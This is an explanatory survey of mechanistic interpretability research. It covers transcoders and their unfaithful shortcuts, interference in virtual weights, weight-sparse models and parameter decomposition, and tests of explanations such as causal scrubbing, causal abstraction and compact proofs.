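p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

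For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature is inactive when only one of the three numbers is 1. At p, p·x is 3, so the activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. A feature like this appeared when p made up just 5% of the data, and the features for the three separate numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

The layer treats p like any other input, but anyone who read this transcoder would conclude that the layer had memorised p. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorising feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because it changes all three numbers together.

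The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, captures this difference. When Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorising feature disappeared, though some of the remaining features were still slightly off. He presents these results as preliminary. He doubts that a perfect match is desirable, because superposition may add small entries to the layer's Jacobian that don't correspond to anything useful.

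Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a transcoder's Jacobian matches the original layer's in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that closely match single neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together scored only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the strongest neurons did as well as the transcoder or better. Given Olah's doubt, 0.3 may overstate the problem, and the measure covers only very small changes to the input. Still, most of the dictionary seems to contribute little to reproducing how the layer responds to its input, which casts doubt on graphs built from those features.

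### Shortcuts across layers

Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder can't differ much from the original model's computation, because it has to match the model after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this constraint, because one feature can help reconstruct many later layers directly, without passing through any feature in between.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in the Copenhagen analogy from the previous section. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two sets of features then keep strengthening each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this. Repeated strengthening is plausible in the original model because the residual stream vector tends to grow from layer to layer and normalisation divides by its size. The model therefore has to keep boosting old information for later layers to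 read it.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, Georg Lange and colleagues argue that training actively encourages such shortcuts. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ:

1. The first layer has two neurons for each pair of inputs. For a and b, one neuron computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and the other does the same with a and b swapped, so one of them outputs 1 if a and b differ. The other two neurons treat c and d in the same way.
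2. The second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

For a two-layer network that computes a logical expression in two steps, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, where four features recognised the four input combinations that make the expression true and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, although the real network needs the intermediate results to produce it. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, recovered the two steps.

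This happens because the sparsity penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. Suppose we use the penalty from the previous section with c = 1, an activation of 1 and output vectors of length 1. A feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. If it also writes to a second layer, the length of the joined vector rises to √2 and the penalty to 0.89, whereas using a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total to 1.52. The penalty therefore favors using an early feature to produce output that a later feature would otherwise produce.

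Lange and colleagues looked for signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in a matching way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, the first two layers supplied nearly all the contributions to the answer with a cross-layer transcoder, whereas the contributions built up evenly across layers with ordinary transcoders.

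The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "sublicense, and/or". With ordinary transcoders, features for any form of "sell" combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model uses general grammar with a memorised correction. The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and in an invented licence it shifted the model towards forms such as "printing". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph looked as if the model had only memorised the text.

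Nobody knows the true circuit, and Lange and colleagues admit that the ordinary transcoders might show structure that the model doesn't have. The suppression experiment makes that less likely, since it changed the original model's grammar in the expected way on unfamiliar text. But it doesn't show how much the model relies on the verb features when it reproduces the real licence.

Commenters questioned whether the toy result matters. One noted that a single layer can solve the logic problem, and that the licence example may show only that one transcoder missed one feature. Lange replied that a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to teach people how the original model solved the task, and that the penalty makes such omissions systematic. Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values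 other than 1 and −1. Lange liked the test but thought it wasn't enough to establish faithfulness, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input but use different steps.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because interventions also test predictions. Two methods that give the same output for every input will usually give different outputs when someone changes an intermediate value. In the toy network, disabling the second-layer neuron removes the answer, which nobody could predict from the lookup table.

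### Better scores without better faithfulness

Lange and colleagues proposed penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, or letting it write only to the next few layers, but had not tested either idea. A commenter who had tried the separate penalty on a Qwen 3 model saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

Training a transcoder to match the model's final output doesn't reliably help either. In a GPT-2 experiment described in the joint report on Neuronpedia, this training brought the stand-in's predictions closer to the original's, reducing a standard measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

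Recent work has improved the graph scores themselves. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, gave a transcoder for Qwen3-8B a fixed budget of 360 active features per token and let training decide how to divide them among the model's 36 layers. They compared this with a fixed 10 features per layer and with the JumpReLU method that Ameisen and colleagues had used, though with a different sparsity penalty. The scores are averages over 100 prompts:

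| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed number per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and the method also speeds up training. However, the transcoder used 13.8 features in layer 3 and only 0.9 in the last layer. Like Lange and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues attribute the heavy use of early layers to the small penalty for writing to later layers. They tested reconstruction, graph scores and training speed, but not whether perturbations have the same effects in the stand-in and the original model.

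The replacement score can't answer that question, and it may even be higher when a transcoder takes shortcuts. In the earlier example, a path through four features scored 0.59. If a transcoder skipped three of those features and still got 90% of the input right at each remaining step, the score would rise to 0.81, whether or not the model itself performs the skipped steps.

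## Reading circuits from the weights across all inputs

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. The graph for "calc: 36+59=" doesn't show which features matter for 47 + 28, or what its features do in ordinary text. The _6 + _9 feature, for example, also helps with journal citations. Researchers can trace more prompts, but they can't rule out a mechanism that operates only on prompts nobody has tried.

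An account that holds for every input would be more like a program's code. Its features would have to mean the same thing in every context, and each connection between them would need a fixed strength. The weights are the natural place to look for those strengths, since they don't change from prompt to prompt.

### Virtual weights

The virtual weight between two transcoder features is the dot product d · e, where d is the direction the first one writes to the residual stream and e is the direction the later one reads. (For a cross-layer feature, it is the sum of these products over all the layers it writes to before the later feature reads.)

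Suppose a "French text" feature writes (3, 1) to a two-dimensional stream. Its virtual weight to a "French article" feature that reads along (0.5, 0.5) is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Its virtual weight to an "Arabic script" feature that reads along (0.7, −0.1) is also 2.1 − 0.1 = 2. But if the Arabic feature never fires on French text, because its threshold or other inputs keep it off, that second connection never affects the model's behavior.

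Researchers call such connections interference weights. They are hard to avoid because the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

They tried to correct for this by counting how often two features are active together. Their score, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

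TWERA = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where V is the virtual weight, a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and E is an average over a large sample of text. If the French feature has an activation of 4 whenever the article feature is active, that connection scores 2 × 4 = 8. The Arabic connection scores 0. For the game feature, this correction removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

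Many tiny virtual weights get high TWERA scores just because their features are often active together, so the ranking can reflect the text more than the weights. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and the connection scores 0 even though it causes the inhibition. And because the scores depend on a sample of text, they no longer describe the model on every input.

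Another option is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues kept only those active on at least 10 of their 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the remaining connections made sense without correction. The result covers addition in general rather than a single sum, but it doesn't cover what those features do outside addition.

### Telling real weights from interference

The toy model of superposition already contains interference weights. A circuit that only copies five features should have weights of 0 between different features, but in the pentagon those weights are 0.31 and −0.81.

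Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied larger versions in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. When they trained two models with different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated circuit, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate the two kinds.

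They considered two definitions of interference. One is the difference between a model's weights and the weights it would have with enough room for every feature. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. Both take a great deal of computation to apply, because the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and therefore hundreds of trillions of feature pairs. Scores that need less computation, including TWERA, looked promising in the toy model for keeping the weights that matter most to the loss, though all of these results are preliminary.

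It is also unclear whether an explanation can leave out interference weights. They are part of the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah, Turner and Conerly think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced. If the hypothesis is right, an explanation that omits these weights would describe the model on typical text but could fail on inputs chosen to exploit them.

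### A one-layer model with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

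They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. For a weight w from a token to a logit, the effectiveness each time the token occurs is approximately

½ w² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the output in question. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the output it promotes is never plausible. The numbers below are invented:

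| Weight | Probability of the output | Effectiveness | Helpfulness, if the probability is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.000045 | 0.00002 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The model contains an example of a large but ineffective weight. It can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", with "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little harm because other paths outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted by effectiveness instead of size, "E" moved up to second place, behind "T".

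Large weights can be informative. The strongest weights from a feature for Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. But even weights with real effects can mislead when read one at a time. For a feature that fires on line breaks in code, the largest positive weights came from token positions, but the position signal also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens were more informative, since they stop the feature from firing on those tokens.

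Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. Cutting the number to roughly the size of the original model badly hurt performance.

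A better score probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, if the effects of removing weights are additive. Even 2.4% is about 8 million connections in a one-layer model. They attribute this more to the choice of units than to the interference, and suspect that the same computation would look much sparser in units other than tokens and transcoder features, though nobody has found such units yet.

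### Training models with few weights

If a trained model has too many connections to read, researchers can instead train a model that has few. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

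They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task, holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on the training text. The one that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

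1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark. It copies the value of the other neuron, and the sign determines which mark the model writes.

A circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. This led to the testable prediction that a very long list should dilute the signal. On long lists, the full sparse model began omitting the second closing bracket, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation extends beyond the prompts used to find it, and some evidence that dense models share the weakness.

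The circuits hold across a whole task, and Gao, posting as leogao (2025), called them "global rather than datapoint dependent". But a circuit for one task need not describe everything its parts do. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the model. The main components of the list circuit have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

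Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on general text rather than on a chosen task. They removed a weight, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. On new text, rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero MLP weights they sampled from one of the OpenAI models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does.

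A circuit search may also find circuits for tasks the model doesn't perform. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the sparse training on simple stories and then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task: outputting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

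In another test, the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first of two names, and every prompt used in the search had one male and one female name. A circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many searches found only this shortcut, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must have been doing something else. Drori had set removed parts to zero rather than to their averages, and suspects that using averages would give larger but more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the search method, but they don't settle whether sparse training is a good idea.

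The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the leading dense ones. To apply the method to an existing model, they trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect.

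The model in *Sparse Transformer* has ordinary weights but lets only 8 neurons in each MLP layer fire on a token. Circuits with a median of 12 neurons reproduced individual predictions, but each circuit again explains only a single prompt. The reduction in ability seems smaller here. According to a formula fitted to 35 small models, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires making the layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

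Because the model's neurons are known units, it can also be used to check transcoders. The output directions that a transcoder learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest real ones, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. Virtual weights depend directly on these directions, so many connections could still be wrong even with the transcoder.

### Splitting the weights into components

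Parameter decomposition keeps the trained model and splits its weights into simpler pieces. For example,

[3 1; 1 3] = 2 · [1 1; 1 1] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. Each piece on the right reads one direction and writes one direction. On the input (1, 1), the second piece gives zero, so the first can do all the work, and on (1, −1) it is the other way round. Splitting the same matrix into its two rows would also add up correctly, but both rows would be needed on both inputs. Parameter decomposition looks for splits of the first kind.

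Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced the approach in 2025, and stochastic parameter decomposition made it cheaper later that year. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, presented a successor called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. For every token, a small network estimates how important each piece is. Training then aims for four properties:

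| Property | What training penalises |
|---|---|
| The pieces add up to the original weights | Any large remainder |
| Each token needs few pieces | High importance estimates |
| The unneeded pieces are removable in any combination | Changes in the output when training removes them at random, or in the most damaging combination it can find |
| Each piece is simple | Pieces that are important too often |

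The third property addresses a weakness like the one Drori found. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that only tests removing everything at once could discard both pieces even though they are active. VPD's stricter rule counts both as important. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suggested testing circuits the same way.

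The largest language model that Braun and colleagues have decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the October 2026 version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* still lists larger models as future work. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but the method used only about 10,000, averaging 205 per token. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders keep splitting features as their dictionaries grow. The pieces in attention layers often spanned several heads, so the method can describe computations that no single head performs. As a proof of concept, Braun and colleagues edited pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

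VPD produced fewer active MLP pieces than there are neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, counts this as evidence against superposition in MLP layers. But the decomposition could be missing rare mechanisms, since it doesn't fully reproduce the model. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The unneeded pieces are not entirely removable either. A brief search for a damaging combination found one that changed the output moderately, and a search 16 times as long found one that wrecked it. Braun and colleagues want more robustness than this, though they don't think complete robustness would be desirable.

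Parameter decomposition doesn't remove the problem of interference. The pieces still communicate through the residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between them to show similar interference. Braun and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried to measure from the weights alone how strongly pairs of pieces interact in attention. They needed a statistic from real text to determine whether an interaction usually raises or lowers the attention score.

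## Testing a whole explanation: causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and proofs

A circuit's faithfulness score depends only on which parts the circuit contains. The indirect-object circuit would still have kept 87% of the model's logit difference if Wang and colleagues had misdescribed every head in it. They checked the heads' roles with experiments they designed separately for each group of heads. Other researchers have looked for general tests of what a circuit's parts compute. They now often try these tests on a small network that does arithmetic, because people already know how it works.

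### The modular addition network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these early on and only much later learned to add the rest, a delayed jump called grokking. The finished network adds a and b in four steps:

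1. The embedding turns each number into a point on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does this for several frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these values to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
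4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five frequencies are weighted equally, the cosines for that wrong answer add up to about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

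Nanda and colleagues found the calculation that combines the two angles in this network, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark, who later proposed a similar method for much larger language models, could not find it there. The output weights read ten directions from the MLP layer, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The predicted functions of a + b explained 93–98% of the variance along these directions. Only six of 56 frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 roughly followed a simple formula in one frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

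Ablations supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The second result is good evidence that the algorithm produces the right answers. It also means the algorithm describes a slightly better network than the real one, which contains some leftover computation that raises the loss.

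The account also explained the network's sudden improvement on unseen pairs during training. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance with only the five frequencies and its performance without them. Both measures showed the trigonometric method forming gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy rose sharply afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

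Few other networks have both a known algorithm and few enough inputs to check them all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can lead to different mechanisms. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on a closely related task, modular multiplication, seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used the wrong mathematical tool, and that these networks turn multiplication into addition of exponents. For example, modulo 7, the number 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent revealed a sparse set of frequencies and clear groups of neurons.

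### Swapping values that a hypothesis treats as equal

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, derives its checks from the explanation itself. A researcher first states which parts of the network matter and what each one represents. The procedure then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those on which the part should represent the same value if the explanation is right. Parts that supposedly don't matter get activations from any random input. The procedure makes all these replacements together, working back from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

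Suppose a network receives two numbers from 0 to 3, adds them, and answers yes if the sum is at least 4. A researcher thinks instead that it checks each number separately and answers yes if both are at least 2. That rule gives the right answer on 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so it looks plausible.

Under this hypothesis, 0 and 1 are interchangeable, and so are 2 and 3. For the pair (1, 3), the procedure may therefore swap in the activations for 0 and 2. The network then adds 0 and 2 and wrongly answers no. Average accuracy over all pairs and allowed swaps falls from 100% to 81%. Random swaps would give 53%, so the hypothesis recovers 60% of the difference between 53% and 100%. If the researcher had hypothesized that the network passes on the exact numbers, the allowed swaps would have changed nothing and the score would have been 100%.

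Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When they specified how the first two heads get their information, the model kept 88% of its performance. It kept 84% when they specified only the third head's inputs, and 72% when they specified the inputs of all three.

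Percentages like this 72% score are hard to interpret, because a fairly high one can come with a poor loss. The loss at that point was about 1.22, worse than the 0.57 that a model could have achieved by ignoring the string and always giving the same probability. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because this network is very confident and so each mistake adds a lot to its loss.

In a two-layer attention-only model, the standard account of the induction head (match the current token with an earlier copy, then repeat what followed) at first recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction was likely to help. The team then revised the account to let the head match three consecutive tokens, give its query and value access to more of the first layer's output, and treat three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. These changes raised the score to 86%. The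 standard account described a real mechanism but left out much of the information that determines when the head applies it.

Wrong hypotheses can also pass. Suppose three parts of a model add 3, 1 and −1 to the right answer's logit, and the last two add nothing on average when their activations come from random inputs. An explanation that includes only the first part will look complete, because the two omitted effects cancel. Redwood Research cites the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit as a real example of parts that could cause this error. The test also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If exactly the same texts mention a hospital and a doctor, a "doctor" detector and a "hospital" detector allow the same swaps. A hypothesis so vague that it claims only that everything matters gets a perfect score, because it allows no real swaps.

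The team suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would lower its score most, which should expose omissions whose effects cancel out. This would further slow an already slow method, because the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, wrote a few months after publication that he no longer knew what the percentages meant. He later said that the team had stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores, and that he doubted anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. The largest model he mentions testing is GPT-2, and he called the results for the indirect-object task mediocre. Another commenter had applied a handmade version of the test to the modular addition network and reported that the explanation held up quite well.

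### Matching an algorithm's variables to activations

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Causal abstraction also covers swaps that should change it, and requires the network's answer to change as the algorithm predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an algorithm as an abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

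To test this, researchers use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run both the algorithm and the network on a base input, but set one variable to the value it takes on a source input. They then compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network that computes p AND q, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20°:

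h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. Suppose we match h₁ with p and h₂ with q. We use p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, and replace the first variable's base value with its source value. The algorithm now computes 1 AND 1, which is true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is "false".

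This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps of h₁ that fails, so a wrong match can still score fairly high. If we first rotate the hidden values back by 20°, they become exactly p and q, and every swap succeeds. Correct behaviour doesn't guarantee a good match either. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), another small logical network gives the correct output for all four inputs but has an interchange accuracy of 81.25%.

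Nobody knows the correct rotation for a trained network in advance. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. It adjusts the rotation until swaps in the rotated space have the effects that the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

They tested the method on a three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first works out whether each pair matches. Accuracy reached 100% with a learned rotation in the first layer and 60% with a search over groups of neurons; guessing would give 50%. An alternative algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing later, stayed near 50%. The test therefore distinguished two explanations that behavioural testing could not, since both algorithms give the right answers.

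Their other experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. They trained BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. The model again matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time. This algorithm computes how the two words are related, such as whether "car" is more general than "taxi". But the part of the activation that supposedly stored this relation split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, so the model may have stored both words there without having compared them yet. The original test would have given the same result either way, because replacing both words also replaces the relation between them.

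Learned alignment has been used on much larger models than causal scrubbing has. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a version that also learns how many dimensions to give each variable. The algorithms people test this way are still short, with one or a few variables, and someone has to come up with each algorithm before it can be tested.

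### When the search creates the match

A search for the best subspace may find one that changes the answer when patched, even though the model doesn't use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this subspace illusion in 2023. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some fact, but it has no effect on later layers. The second can affect them but is 0 on every normal input. Patching in either coordinate alone from another normal input therefore doesn't change the answer.

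Patching along the diagonal between them, with (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, gives the activation (0, 1). The second coordinate has changed, so the output changes, and the diagonal seems to carry the fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported such cases on the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They suggested checking whether the effect remains after removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore.

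Wu, Geiger and other developers of alignment search replied that this check can also reject explanations both sides consider sound. They blamed the reported cases on how the searches were trained and evaluated. The example still shows why a successful swap needs further checking, since the activation (0, 1) never occurs in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the wider problem of interventions that produce unnatural activations.

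Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised a more basic objection. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between activations and variables to be a rotation, or even linear. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, the network must produce a different activation for each input, and its later layers must be able to produce every output from some activation.

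If every input produces a distinct activation, a powerful enough map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After the swap, it can convert the result into whichever activation makes the network give the predicted answer, so the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Experiments confirmed that this happens. On the pair-comparison task, nonlinear maps gave accuracies above 80% for networks with random weights. On the indirect-object task, they gave 100% for a language model with random weights. The smallest trained models in the Pythia series also matched the algorithm, although they can't do the task.

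Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem with plain rotations. The search could not raise accuracy above chance on a random network of ordinary size. It began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because the larger layer contained more random structure to search.

Requiring a linear map avoids the triviality result, but the test then relies on the network storing the variables linearly, which it may not do. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Their results suggest comparing the trained network with a copy that has random weights, because the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. A match is much stronger evidence if an equally simple map fails on the random copy.

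Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without proposing what that algorithm is. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, then check whether the two sets of variants have distinguishable internal representations. On the indirect-object task, they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average similarity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them, in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but they would need a trustworthy circuit for each model to make the variants, and they would still have to explain the small one.

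### Axioms for a step-by-step explanation

A high score for a whole explanation doesn't say which step is wrong when something fails. In 2025, Palumbo and colleagues proposed axioms that examine an explanation piece by piece. They took the idea from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing computer programs through simplified versions of their values. Four of the axioms concern how closely the explanation and the network must agree, within a chosen tolerance:

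| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Starting from the input, the explanation agrees with the network at every stage |
| Component equivalence | Each step of the explanation agrees with its part of the network when both receive matching inputs |
| Prefix replaceability | The output stays the same if the explanation replaces everything up to a given stage |
| Component replaceability | The output stays the same if the explanation replaces a single part |

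Checking both single parts and everything before them is useful because errors can build up. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 77% of the time. Replacement matters because an explanation could correctly describe information that is present at some stage but that the rest of the network does not use.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to the modular addition network and to a small transformer trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem about whether a set of simple conditions can all be met at once. People can write down the intermediate steps of both models exactly. To apply the axioms to a large language model, someone would first have to provide a description complete enough to run in place of the model's parts.

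### Explanations that shorten a proof

All the tests so far sample inputs or interventions, so they can miss failures in cases nobody tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. They assumed the worst possible value for whatever the explanation left out. A better explanation should therefore allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both.

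The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The almost 17 million possible inputs were few enough to check one by one, so they could compare each guarantee with the true accuracy.

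| Proof | Approximate calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
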